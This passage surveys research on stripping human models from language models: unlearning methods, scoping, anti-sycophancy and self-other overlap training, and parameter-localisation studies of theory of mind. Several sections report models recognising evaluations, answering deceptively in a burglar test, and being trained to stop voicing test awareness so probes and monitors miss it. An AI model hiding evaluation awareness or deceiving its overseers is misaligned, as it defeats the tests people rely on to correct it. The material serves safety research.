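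### Negative preference optimisation

*Negative preference optimisation*, or NPO, limits the push. It adapts a method that trains on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats the forget set as rejected answers and leaves out the preferred ones, as *LLM Unlearning on Noisy Forget Sets* (2025) explains. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}.$$

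Here $\pi_0$ is a frozen copy of the original network and $\beta$ is a positive constant. The ratio $r$ starts at 1 and falls as the answer becomes less likely, and the loss cannot go below zero. Differentiating it gives the push of gradient ascent multiplied by

$$\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}.$$

The first step is therefore the same as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, the multiplier falls to 0.18 once the answer is ten times less likely than before, and to 0.02 once it is a hundred times less likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the multiplier is still 0.77 after the same hundredfold drop, so a small $\beta$ brings back much of the instability. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction* (2026) attributes NPO's greater stability to its bounded loss.

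NPO typically fails in the opposite way, by removing too little. Training eases off once the listed answers have become unlikely, even if the network could still use the same knowledge in other answers or tasks. Xu and colleagues call this superficial forgetting and warn that fine-tuning methods in general are prone to either this or severe damage. NPO also doesn't specify what the network should say instead. Some developers train the network to respond "I don't know" to the forget set, one of the methods that *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) covers. That makes the output tidier, but it teaches a refusal, and a network that refuses to answer a question about Anne may still be able to predict where she will look.

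### Representation misdirection

*Representation misdirection for unlearning*, or RMU, ignores the answers and trains on activations. The developer picks a layer and a random direction $u$ of length 1, which stays fixed. Let $a_\theta(t)$ be the activations at that layer for token $t$ in a text $x$, and $a_0(t)$ the activations of the original network. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in F}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \left\lVert a_\theta(t) - c\,u \right\rVert^2\right] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \in R}\left[\frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x} \left\lVert a_\theta(t) - a_0(t) \right\rVert^2\right],$$

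where $|x|$ is the number of tokens, $c$ sets how far to push, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain set. The first term pulls the activations for every forget text towards the same meaningless point, so the later layers have little to work with. The second term holds the activations for retain texts where they were.

RMU needs only texts, and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) notes that these can contain behaviour as well as knowledge. $c$ is hard to choose because a push large enough to overwhelm activations with a small norm may barely affect those with a large norm. The same paper describes a variant, AdapRMU, that sets $c$ from the norm of the activations. Even with a good $c$, the typical failure is that the network learns to scramble its activations on texts that resemble the forget set. It may then produce nonsense where a network that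 never learned the subject would make a reasonable guess, and the later layers may still hold the knowledge even though their input is scrambled.

For human models, RMU conflicts with the matched examples that make a good test. For theory of mind, the matched forget and retain examples share a story and differ only in the question. These networks read from left to right, so the activations for the story are identical in both cases until the question begins. RMU would then train the same activations to be both random and unchanged. If both versions are equally common, the best compromise for a shared token is

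$$a_\theta(t) = \frac{c\,u + \alpha\, a_0(t)}{1 + \alpha},$$

which partly scrambles the story for both questions. A developer could apply the first term only to the tokens after the question starts. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, that would disrupt the final lookups that Prakash and colleagues traced, but it would leave the markers beside the characters and drinks in place. Nobody seems to have tried it.

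### Subtracting a weight change

Xu and colleagues also list methods that edit weights directly. One of them starts by making the network better at the unwanted behaviour. Let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\theta_+$ the weights after fine-tuning on good examples of, say, persuasion. The developer then moves the weights the other way:

$$\theta' = \theta_0 - \lambda\,(\theta_+ - \theta_0).$$

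This method could work better than gradient ascent for removing a skill, because the examples show the skill working and the developer need not list wrong answers. But the difference $\theta_+ - \theta_0$ includes everything the fine-tuning changed. If the examples are charity appeals, it will include their tone, and subtracting it might make the network sound cold but leave it just as good at finding out what a donor cares about.

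With any of these methods, a low loss is weak evidence that the knowledge has been removed, because none of the losses above compares the edited network with a reference model that never learned the material. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, sort unlearning methods by whether they aim to remove knowledge or only to suppress its effects, and criticize surveys arranged by technique for overlooking the difference.

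### Limiting a network to what it needs

In 2023 Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, proposed a broader use for these methods, which he called *scoping*. He argued that a network used for high-stakes work should keep only the knowledge it needs for that work, and he listed human psychology among the subjects that some networks might not need. His main reason was that developers cannot foresee every way a network might fail, but they can prevent even unforeseen failures by removing the abilities those failures would require.

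*Active* scoping removes listed abilities, as the methods above do. *Passive* scoping keeps listed abilities and lets the rest go, for instance by training a smaller network to copy the large one only on the tasks the developer wants. Passive scoping is attractive for removing human models because the developer doesn't have to list everything the network must not know about people. A company that wants transit designs, for example, can collect transit problems instead.

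Passive scoping faces two difficulties. The first is that large networks may retain what they learned in initial training even when later training never uses it, and Casper himself pointed to evidence of this. The second is specific to the audit argument. If engineers rated the transit designs used for training, predicting the engineers is part of doing well on the intended task, so passive scoping would presumably remove the network's knowledge of novelists but keep its model of the engineers.

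Casper divided the things one might remove into facts, tendencies and skills, and said he knew of little work on editing skills. Theory of mind is a skill. An early objection to his proposal was that a network ignorant of manipulation cannot recognise when somebody is manipulating it, and this also applies with some force to removing theory of mind. One reply to Casper asked for networks that are not manipulative but still notice manipulation in others, which would mean changing a tendency and leaving the human model in place.

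### Unlearning facts about people

No one appears to have published an attempt to make a language model unlearn theory of mind, persuasion, manipulation or knowledge of evaluators. *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, 2025) names unlearning as a promising way to limit the risks of theory of mind while keeping its uses, but reports no test of the idea. Xu and colleagues list eight unlearning benchmarks, all of which target harmful content, private information or copyrighted text.

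Two of the eight do concern people. TOFU contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. A researcher fine-tunes a network on all of them and then tries to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. Because the authors are invented, the reference model takes little compute to produce. The researcher can fine-tune the same starting network on only the remaining authors.

*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) reports results for a token-by-token variant of NPO. The scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how readily the network reproduces the answers. They come from the smallest unlearning task, which removes 1%, or two authors.

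| Network and questions | Forgotten authors, before | Forgotten authors, after | Other authors, before | Other authors, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, original wording | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| Llama, reworded | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Phi, original wording | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Phi, reworded | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

The forgetting also extends to reworded questions. Llama lost about a seventh of its score on authors it was supposed to keep, while Phi, a smaller network, lost almost nothing on them but forgot less about the authors it was meant to forget. The table shows results for one setting of the method, and other settings change the balance between forgetting and retention. Another setting lowered Phi's score to 0.06 on the forgotten authors and 0.41 on the others.

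TOFU probably overstates how well the methods work, though, because networks learn its facts in a final round of fine-tuning. *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) describes tests of unlearning on four sets of facts. Networks had learned three of the sets in their original training, and after unlearning, brief retraining on some of those facts brought others back. This did not happen with the fourth set, random birthdays that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. Roger concludes that facts added late may be an unreliable test of unlearning, but notes that he has seen this with only one dataset.

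RWKU avoids that problem by using 200 famous people, whom networks learned about in their original training. It gives the developer a person's name but no forget set, so the developer has to produce one, for example by having the network write down what it has learned about the person. RWKU then tests for remaining knowledge with direct questions, indirect questions and prompts designed to get round a refusal. It also checks that the network can still answer questions about the person's associates. This is much closer to a real request, but there is no reference model to compare with, because retraining a large network with every mention of a celebrity removed is too expensive. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* finds that reported outcomes depend on how researchers build the target, the retained data and the recovery tests. This is one reason not to assume that a method with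 a good TOFU score will work on real people, still less on theory of mind.

### Why forgetting a person is different

Suppose unlearning removes everything a network learned about a novelist, including her name, birthplace and books. A user then pastes in a letter in which she thanks her publisher too warmly for a late royalty cheque. The network can still infer from the letter alone that she is annoyed, doesn't want to say so, and would be interested in an offer from a rival publisher.

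Facts about one person are mostly separate. A person's birthplace does not follow from their spouse's job, for example, so a developer can list such facts, and removing them need not affect much else. The ability to model people also applies to strangers and to material the network first encounters in the prompt, which a forget set of particular stories cannot cover. The set can only provide examples from which the training must generalise. Unlearning research has mostly rewarded narrow forgetting instead, since a method does well on TOFU by forgetting two authors and retaining 198 very similar ones.

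Roger is more hopeful about unlearning skills. He argues that most skills rest on information, as writing Python rests on knowing its syntax, and that developers could make a model unlearn this information like any other fact. Theory of mind might similarly rest on rules such as "people don't know what happened while they were out of the room". A reply to his post argues instead that networks use different circuits for memorised facts and for skills, and that skills may be easier to edit because researchers can interpret their circuits. The lookback work somewhat supports the reply's view. Both views could be right if a network stores the rules about who knows what as facts but applies them with skill circuits.

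A network may be able to infer again what it has lost. Roger thinks removal still helps if the network has to do this in written reasoning that somebody monitors. That seems a reasonable expectation for knowledge about evaluators. A network that has lost the information that graders reward long answers would need some reasoning to infer it again, and a sentence like "the grader will probably prefer more detail" is easy to spot. Monitoring is unlikely to help in the same way with other people's false beliefs, because networks can track those without writing anything.

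### Training a network not to use what it knows

Many developers would accept a network that retains its learned models of people, as long as those models don't affect its behavior. They can fine-tune for this directly, and the clearest example is training against sycophancy.

In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google built training examples from claims with known truth values. Each prompt included an invented user's opinion of the claim, chosen at random to be right or wrong. The target answer always followed the truth, so the opinion didn't help predict it. The researchers left out claims that the network couldn't judge on its own, since it could only have learned to guess on those. After brief fine-tuning, Google's PaLM models repeated the user's views less often, including on political questions that the training had not covered.

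This design is worth copying for other human models because it precisely targets the use of the knowledge. It still suppresses the knowledge rather than removing it, because the loss doesn't penalise the network for representing the user's opinion as long as the answer doesn't depend on it. The design also needs questions whose answers the developer knows. To do the same for a grader, a developer would need cases where the grader's verdict differs from the truth, which brings back the engineer's problem of listing bugs that she can't see.

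*Self-other overlap* training goes after deception in a different way. Marc Carauleanu and colleagues at AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, wrote pairs of prompts that differ in whether they concern the network itself or somebody else. They then fine-tuned the network to make its activations for the two more alike, using a loss of the form

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SOO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\lVert a_\theta(\text{self}) - a_\theta(\text{other}) \right\rVert^2\right].$$

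The method assumes that to deceive somebody, a network must distinguish its own knowledge from the other party's. In the main test, a burglar asks the network which room holds a valuable object, and the network has a reason to name the wrong one. In results reported in 2024, deceptive answers fell from 73.6% to 17.2% in Mistral-7B, from 100% to 9.3% in Gemma-2-27B, and from 100% to 2.7% in a network with 78 billion parameters.

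Those are large drops, but a network could also pass the test just by becoming more likely to name the room with the valuable object, since that is the honest answer. And if the method does what its name suggests, it weakens a distinction that theory of mind requires. Somebody who cannot separate what they know from what Anne knows will expect her to look for her fork in the bedroom, even if she doesn't know it is there. This is an advantage for a developer who wants to remove theory of mind, but a drawback to measure for one who wants an honest assistant.

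### Training changes aimed at evaluation awareness

Anthropic changed the training of Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model, partly to reduce evaluation awareness. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, says that, as he understands it, the awareness of the earlier Sonnet 4.5 came mostly from the stage of training meant to align it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5, the company excluded prompts resembling the honeypots it uses as tests. It kept material in which users face a problem with a convenient but unethical solution, so that the model would learn to reason about such requests. To reduce awareness, Anthropic only removed training material and did not directly train the model against recognising or mentioning tests.

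At first this seemed to work. Mentions of being tested were less frequent in an early snapshot than in Sonnet 4.5. But they became more frequent as training went on, and the finished model made them about as often as Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic cannot fully explain the rise, but suspects it came from training that encouraged the model to think about why a user might be asking something, since one reason to send a tempting prompt is to test the model.

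If that is right, the company removed one source of evaluation awareness and added another. The second would be hard to give up, because a careful assistant notices misuse by asking what a user is really after, which means applying theory of mind to whoever wrote the prompt.

Anthropic also looked for what the model had learned about its evaluators by having it continue transcripts with text other than the assistant's replies. When it wrote the user's next message in one of the misalignment tests, it sometimes wrote that this was a test and, in rare cases, wrote instructions for grading the transcript. When it wrote an analysis of a transcript, it tended to assess qualities that a grader would plausibly have checked, such as sycophancy in a personal conversation. The finished model could therefore make reasonable guesses about what its evaluators wanted, and none of the training changes had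 targeted those guesses.

A developer could instead train the statements away. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* to see what would be left. They first fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional family of models that print the sign § whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Qwen began to print the sign, but it also reasoned at length about whether it was in a test. The researchers had another model remove that reasoning from Qwen's answers but keep the sign, then trained Qwen to prefer the edited versions.

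The next table compares the original network with the trained one. For each kind of prompt, it shows which statements are more common, those that the prompt looks like a test question or those that somebody is evaluating the model.

| Prompts | Original network mentions it | Trained network mentions it | Trained network prints § |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, exam questions | 34.5% | 17.0% | 99.7% |
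| TruthfulQA, common misconceptions | 43.0% | 20.0% | 99.9% |
| BBH, reasoning puzzles | 44.5% | 11.0% | 63.2% |
| HarmBench, harmful requests | 14.0% | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| SG-Bench, jailbreaks | 29.5% | 0.5% | 19.8% |
| WildChat, real conversations | 9.5% | 1.0% | 14.8% |

On exam questions, the trained network printed the sign nearly every time but mentioned a test much less often than before, so training had reduced the statements without removing the network's ability to recognize a test. The sign is an imperfect measure because the researchers also trained the network to print it on benchmark questions, so it may partly be a response to their format. But format alone would not explain why the rate on HarmBench rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when the system prompt described the interaction as an evaluation. On harmful requests, the trained network printed the sign less often than the original network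 had mentioned a test, so either training also reduced recognition or the sign missed some of it.

The researchers then tried to detect the hidden recognition with probes and other tools built on the original network, but none worked reliably. A developer who trained a network this way might therefore lose the easiest way to notice that it recognises tests and have no dependable replacement.

Something similar may already have happened unintentionally. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK's AI Security Institute for two successive Claude models. When asked after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of evaluations and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. But the rate at which the models raised the possibility unprompted fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6.

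How much the statements affect behaviour is disputed. Donnelly and colleagues describe one experiment in which adding or deleting such reasoning changed how often models acted covertly, and another, on open-weight reasoning models, in which it had little or no effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are abilities that vary independently. If so, fine-tuning could change any one of them without changing the others, and a fall in the rate of statements would not show which had changed.

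### What training on approval may teach

Training towards sycophancy appears to make a network better at noticing tests. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* fine-tuned four open-weight models, two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family and two from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, on examples of agreeing with the user. Each model had also learned from synthetic documents that language models add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, only when AI researchers are evaluating them. The test gave each model 100 programming requests, half with a paragraph in a researcher's style, full of technical terms and citations, and half with a paragraph in an ordinary user's style. A model counted as more aware if it was more accurate at adding type hints for the researcher-style requests and leaving them out for the others.

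Sycophantic fine-tuning raised this score in all four models. The p-values were 0.012, 0.016 and 0.037 for three of them and 0.089 for GPT-OSS-20B. A strict correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, and only one model's result meets that threshold. The effect is probably real because the score rose in all four models, but its size is uncertain.

It is less clear that the score measures awareness of evaluation. The models had to notice who was writing, which is what a user model does. Agreeing with a user also depends on noticing who the user is and what they are likely to think. The fine-tuning may have taught the models to attend to the author of a prompt, which would have raised their scores on the test.

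Either reading implies a problem for training on approval. A network trained on people's ratings scores better by learning what those raters like, which seems to strengthen the same sensitivity to the author that helps it recognize a researcher. A developer who unlearned an evaluator model and then resumed training on ratings could expect the network to relearn it. Training against sycophancy may have the reverse effect and make a network worse at recognizing tests. This is an open question that would be easy to test with the same prompts.

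In the same paper, telling models in the system prompt that they were helping a real user didn't stop them from classifying between 15% and 55% of interactions as evaluations. Casper's rule was that a scoping method should at least outperform an instruction to the network to act as if it were scoped, which is a low standard here.

### Choosing a method

| Method | What it needs | What it changes | Human model it could plausibly reach |
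|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Answers to make unlikely; a retain set | Weights, with a push that grows as the answers disappear | Facts about particular people |
| NPO | The same, and a frozen copy of the network | Weights, with a push that fades | Facts about particular people; perhaps a grader's known preferences |
| RMU | Texts on the subject; a retain set that differs from them early on | Activations at one layer for such texts | Psychology as a subject |
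| Subtracting a weight change | Good examples of the behaviour | Everything that learning the behaviour changed | Persuasion or flattery, as tendencies |
| Training against sycophancy | Questions with known answers and irrelevant opinions | Whether the opinion affects the answer | Use of the user model |
| Self-other overlap | Matched prompts about the network and others | How differently the network represents itself and others | Deception; possibly theory of mind |
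| Dropping training material | Control of the training; a guess at the cause | What later training adds | Evaluation awareness, in part |
| Training statements away | Edited reasoning | What the network writes | None, though it hides evaluation awareness |

A developer who wants to weaken an evaluator model has the best chance by combining unlearning with training on positive examples. Answers that the grader is known to overrate can serve as the forget set for NPO, and correct answers that it underrates can serve as the positive examples, which teach the network what to do instead. The developer should first check that the network predicts the grader, because Xu and colleagues report that a benchmark that doesn't match what the network knew beforehand can overstate or understate how well an unlearning method works.

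Unlearning graders one at a time may not scale. Each round shifts the weights a little, and Xu and colleagues describe how these shifts accumulate, so that later rounds can undo earlier ones or weaken abilities the developer meant to keep. A company with three automatic graders could manage this, but one that hires new raters every month would do better to train on many graders at once, mixing their mistakes so that following any one grader no longer increases the model's reward.

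## Cutting out the parameters used to reason about beliefs

In unlearning, a training program determines which weights change. A developer who knew which weights a network uses to model people could instead delete only those. In 2021 Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, suggested that something like this might one day work. He wanted a way to ensure that *microscope AI*, a system that people study to find out what it has learned, does not model humans.

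### Knowledge neurons

Hubinger's hope came from research on much simpler knowledge. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for individual facts in BERT. Each of BERT's 12 layers computes 3,072 intermediate numbers per token, called *neurons*, and each neuron adds its own stored vector to the activations in proportion to its value. The researchers had BERT complete sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and gave every neuron a score:

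$$\mathrm{Attr}(w) = \bar{w} \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{w})}{\partial w}\, d\alpha.$$

Here $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal value and $P$ is the probability of "Dublin" when the neuron has a given value. The integral adds up the effect of raising the neuron from zero to $\bar{w}$. The researchers called a neuron a *knowledge neuron* if it scored highly on most wordings of the same fact.

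Hubinger and Christiano argued over the figures in the first draft. Switching off about 6 of BERT's roughly 40,000 neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 40%. For a whole relation, such as place of birth, switching off about 20 neurons made BERT lose about half its correct answers.

Christiano agreed that these neurons mattered for these facts, but not that the facts were stored there. A network can be fragile, so damaging a few neurons may spoil its answers on a topic even if the facts are stored elsewhere. A 40% drop also leaves most of the probability in place. Hubinger replied that finding even the first 40% of where a fact is stored would be progress, though he did not claim the paper had done so.

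Christiano also doubted that the neurons did only one job. Removing them lowered the probability of other correct answers by 0.4%, which the draft treated as almost no change. But developers train networks like BERT with *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network, so they should still work after losing 10% of their neurons. Christiano estimated that losing 10% at this rate would make correct answers 50 times less likely. Compounding his figures gives a factor of only about seven, but that is still much more damage than he would expect from removing random neurons.

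He also suspected that the score was just a roundabout way to find neurons whose removal does harm. The formula supports this. Since only one neuron changes, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the probability lost when that neuron alone is switched off. The method therefore selects neurons because removing them lowers an answer's probability, so it is unsurprising that removing several of them lowers it more.

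The version that Dai and colleagues published in 2022 has smaller numbers. Each fact has 4.13 knowledge neurons on average, and switching them off lowers the probability of the right answer by 29.03%, compared with 1.47% for neurons chosen only because they were highly active. The researchers also tried to erase four relations by setting the stored vectors of 20 neurons to zero, and measured the result by *perplexity*. A perplexity of 28 means a network is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 28 equally likely words. For country of citizenship, perplexity rose from 28.0 to 38.3, while for the other relations it rose from 143.6 to 149.5. Even after the attempted erasure, BERT was less uncertain about citizenship than about most other relations, though partly because there are few countries to choose from.

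Other researchers later used the same method on grammar. They found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", but suppressing them reversed at most 5.2% of the network's predictions. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that often precedes plural nouns though grammar doesn't require it to. That neuron seems to respond to which words tend to appear together at least as much as to a grammatical rule.

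### A mask for theory of mind

In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues looked for the weights used for theory of mind. Their preprint dates from April 2025, and *npj Artificial Intelligence* published a version on 28 August, according to the Stevens Institute of Technology, where two of the researchers work. The preprint covers 15 open-weight networks and describes the procedure in four steps.

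1. The researchers wrote stories with the same structure as Kosinski's false-belief and true-belief tasks. For each story $i$, they computed the gradient $g_{ij}$, which is how fast the loss on the answer changes as weight $j$ changes. They then scored each weight by its average squared gradient, $F_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i g_{ij}^2$, an estimate of its *Fisher information*.
2. In each weight matrix, they marked the highest-scoring fraction $\kappa$ of the weights. This set is the theory-of-mind *mask*.
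3. They made a second mask in the same way from ordinary web text, and removed from the first mask every weight that was also in the second. Without this step, the cut also did serious damage to general text prediction.
4. They replaced each remaining weight in the mask with the average of the unmasked weights in its matrix.

The first step squares the gradients before averaging them so that positive and negative values don't cancel. If a weight has a gradient of 3 on one story and −3 on another, the average gradient is 0, which makes the weight look irrelevant, but its Fisher score is 9. Near the end of training, average gradients are close to zero, and a small change $\delta$ to a weight with Fisher score $F_j$ raises the loss by about $\frac{1}{2}F_j\delta^2$. This approximation is rough here, because replacing a weight with an average can be a large change.

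The masks mark only a tiny fraction of the weights. In Llama-3-8B, $\kappa$ was 0.003%, or about 500 of the 16.8 million weights in a typical query matrix. Across the networks, $\kappa$ ranged from 0.0002% to 0.005%.

The next table gives the percentage of correct answers for seven of the networks. Wu and colleagues average over eight kinds of story, two with false beliefs and six true-belief controls. The table also shows the average for each of these two groups.

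| Network | All eight | False belief | True belief | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 61.69 → 49.00 | 57.0 → 26.0 | 63.3 → 56.7 | 6.14 → 7.46 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 60.81 → 51.69 | 77.8 → 80.0 | 55.2 → 42.3 | 8.30 → 8.25 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.88 → 47.88 | 72.5 → 35.0 | 62.3 → 52.2 | 7.22 → 8.37 |
| Qwen2-7B | 64.69 → 47.81 | 38.8 → 38.8 | 73.3 → 50.8 | 7.14 → 7.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.88 → 43.44 | 48.8 → 18.8 | 72.9 → 51.7 | 6.85 → 8.12 |
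| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 38.25 → 38.13 | 14.5 → 33.8 | 46.2 → 39.6 | 7.46 → 8.20 |
| Jamba-1.5-Mini | 61.81 → 63.44 | 67.3 → 67.8 | 60.0 → 62.0 | 7.77 → 7.67 |

Changing so few weights lowered Qwen2.5-7B's average by a remarkable 23 points. But a network that had lost only theory of mind would fail the false-belief questions and still pass the true-belief ones, as in the example of Anne's fork. Llama-3-8B comes closest to this pattern, though it still answered about a quarter of the false-belief questions correctly.

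Of the 14 networks other than Jamba, only five lost more on false beliefs than on true ones. Some of the smallest already had low false-belief scores, which had little room to fall. That doesn't explain Qwen2-7B, whose false-belief average stayed the same while its true-belief average fell by more than 22 points. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the overall average barely moved because large changes in both directions nearly cancelled out. Its score on one of the two false-belief tests rose from 18.5 to 54.5 after the cut that was supposed to impair theory of mind.

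Wu and colleagues describe the rise in perplexity as marginal, which is accurate for some networks, but in Llama-3-8B perplexity rose by more than a fifth. That took it most of the way to 7.82, the perplexity of the intact Llama-3.2-3B, which has fewer than half as many weights.

### What the cut broke

Wu and colleagues traced the damage to the way the networks keep track of word order. An attention head compares a *query* from the current token with a *key* from each token so far, and takes information from the tokens whose keys match best. All the networks except Jamba use *rotary position embedding*, or RoPE, which splits queries and keys into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The match between a query at position $i$ and a key at position $j$ is then

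$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_m (q_i^m)^{\top} M(j-i, m)\, k_j^m,$$

where $q_i^m$ and $k_j^m$ are the $m$-th pairs before rotation, and $M$ rotates a pair by an angle proportional to the distance between the tokens. Some pairs turn quickly with distance and others slowly. In these networks, a few slow pairs have much larger values than the rest, and the weights in the mask cluster around the same pairs.

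The cut also disturbs *attention sinks*. Most heads give much of their attention to the first token of the text, which seems to hold attention that isn't needed elsewhere. This depends on the angle between the query and the first token's key. Where sinks had shifted, the cut widened that angle from 66.46 to 69.22 degrees and slightly shortened both vectors. These changes lower the match between the two vectors from about 21.8 to 17.7, so attention spreads to other tokens. In layer 10, more than 30% of the sinks shifted. In one example from layer 0, a head that had attended to words like "the" and "of" began attending to commas.

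Damage of this kind should also affect tasks unrelated to minds, and it did. Wu and colleagues asked the networks to repeat passages of up to 100 tokens word for word. Most of the networks with RoPE became significantly worse at this after the cut, especially on longer passages. MMLU scores also fell in most networks. The researchers note that scores fell most in subjects such as business ethics, which they consider close to theory of mind, and hardly fell in some factual and mathematical subjects. That might reflect a link with social reasoning, but questions about moral scenarios and logical fallacies also tend to require close reading of a passage, and disturbed attention would make this harder.

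Jamba, which doesn't use RoPE, did about as well on the tests as the other networks, but no mask size lowered its score. If the procedure found theory of mind wherever it existed, it should have found some in Jamba, though this is only one network. Wu and colleagues conclude that Jamba handles these tasks by a different mechanism. A simpler reading is that the procedure finds weights critical for position, and Jamba has no weights of that kind.

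Denghui Zhang, one of the researchers, says in the Stevens account that networks use their built-in patterns for tracking positions to form internal "beliefs". This is plausible, since Prakash and colleagues found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct answers a question about Carla by matching markers through attention. Disturbing attention would presumably disrupt this matching, but it would also disrupt any other lookup. Similarly, someone who has lost their glasses may fail a written false-belief test even though they understand other people as well as before. The cut looks much more like damage to mechanisms that many abilities share than like the deletion of a model of people.

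### Weak points in the search

For each network, the researchers tried 25 values of $\kappa$ and reported the one with the largest fall in theory-of-mind performance. This exaggerates the effect, since some of the difference between values will be chance. But chance cannot explain the whole fall, because the researchers also changed random weights over the same range of $\kappa$ and saw virtually no effect.

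The random control is a weak test, though. Most weights in a large network make little difference individually, so any method that finds important weights will do more damage than choosing weights at random. A more informative control would use weights that are equally important for answering questions about stories that don't involve beliefs.

Subtracting general-purpose weights has a similar problem. This step protects only the weights that rank in the top few per 100,000 for ordinary text, so the procedure can cut a weight just below that threshold even though it is still extremely important for language. The two masks also come from different tasks. The researchers measured the loss at every token for web text, but only at the last token for the stories, where the network must retrieve an object or place from several sentences back. Weights needed for retrieval over that distance could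 score highly on the stories and lower on web text, whether or not the story involves a belief. The examples given from the story set include questions about where the keys really are.

These findings concern a narrow set of stories. *Social reasoning in AI traced to an extremely small set of parameters* (Petrova, 2025) reports that the researchers leave open whether similar patterns underlie subtler skills, such as detecting irony or a faux pas.

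### What a convincing localisation would show

If researchers had located the parameters a network uses for theory of mind, removing them would make the network fail on false beliefs but still follow the rest of the story. The network should also still handle stories that have the same structure but no mind in them, such as one about an outdated printed bus timetable, which differs from the real schedule in the same way that a false belief differs from the truth.

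Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, used contrasts like this to choose what to cut. They selected at most 1% of the *units*, the individual numbers in each layer's output, choosing those whose responses differed most between control stories and stories that require theory of mind. They set these units to zero in 20 networks. For comparison, they zeroed the same number of units whose responses differed least.

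Cutting the selected units lowered accuracy on theory-of-mind tests by 0.25 on the scale of the study's statistical model, averaged over all networks and selection methods. This drop was only 0.06 larger than the drop from the control cut (95% interval 0.02 to 0.11), so cutting the control units must have done about three-quarters as much damage. The remaining effect is probably real, but it is small and not confined to theory of mind. The cut harmed the understanding of implied meaning about as much, and it also harmed the ability to track which object is where. General grammar and inference tests showed no clear decline.

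The largest selective effect so far comes from an experiment on a very small network, Pythia-1B. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that designs and runs experiments on other networks. The system used Fisher scores to rank Pythia-1B's attention heads. The test questions contrasted a known fact with somebody's belief. For example, James believes that the 2026 World Cup final is in Los Angeles, but it is in New Jersey. Zeroing one head in layer 4 lowered accuracy on what the person believes from 0.86 to 0.34, while accuracy on the real fact was still 0.71 and perplexity rose only from 7.96 to 8.05. Zeroing three other heads lowered accuracy on the fact from 0.78 to 0.21 and raised accuracy on the belief to 1.00.

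Damage in both directions is much better evidence than a single fall, because a generally broken network would do worse on both kinds of question. But the prompt states James's belief outright, so the network can answer by repeating "Los Angeles" without inferring anything. The first head may just help the network copy from the prompt, and the other three may help it answer from its own memory instead. Replacing James with a misprinted poster would test this, because if the same heads mattered just as much, they would have little to do with minds.

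Researchers must also be able to redirect the answer, not just spoil it. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave networks prompts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", with the two sentences in random order. They looked for small sets of directions in the activations that control the answer, and found two parts, which they call the *value slot* and the *router*. The value slot carries the colour. The router acts at the end of the question and determines whether the network answers with the believed colour or the real one.

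Copying the belief router's activations from a prompt about another object in a third colour made the network switch from the cup's real colour to the believed one in every case, and it never gave the third colour. Projecting the belief router out of OLMo-2-7B's activations lowered accuracy on belief questions from 95.6% to 0%. Answers shifted towards the real colour, as they should if the network had really lost belief attribution. Projecting out eight random directions, or the separate router for reality questions, had almost no effect. These controls are much closer to the target than randomly chosen weights.

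Changing the value slot affected answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about belief. Someone who deleted the slot and tested only belief questions would see the scores collapse, and might well conclude, wrongly, that they had found where the network represents people's beliefs.

Even the router is not yet something a developer could cut out to remove theory of mind, because projecting it out of the activations only suppresses it. The tests were also narrow, since most of the sentences state the belief and all of them ask about a single property such as colour. Steele and colleagues report in a companion paper that networks use the same arrangement for fiction, counterfactuals and other times, so removing a shared router might leave a network unable to keep the events of a novel separate from real ones.

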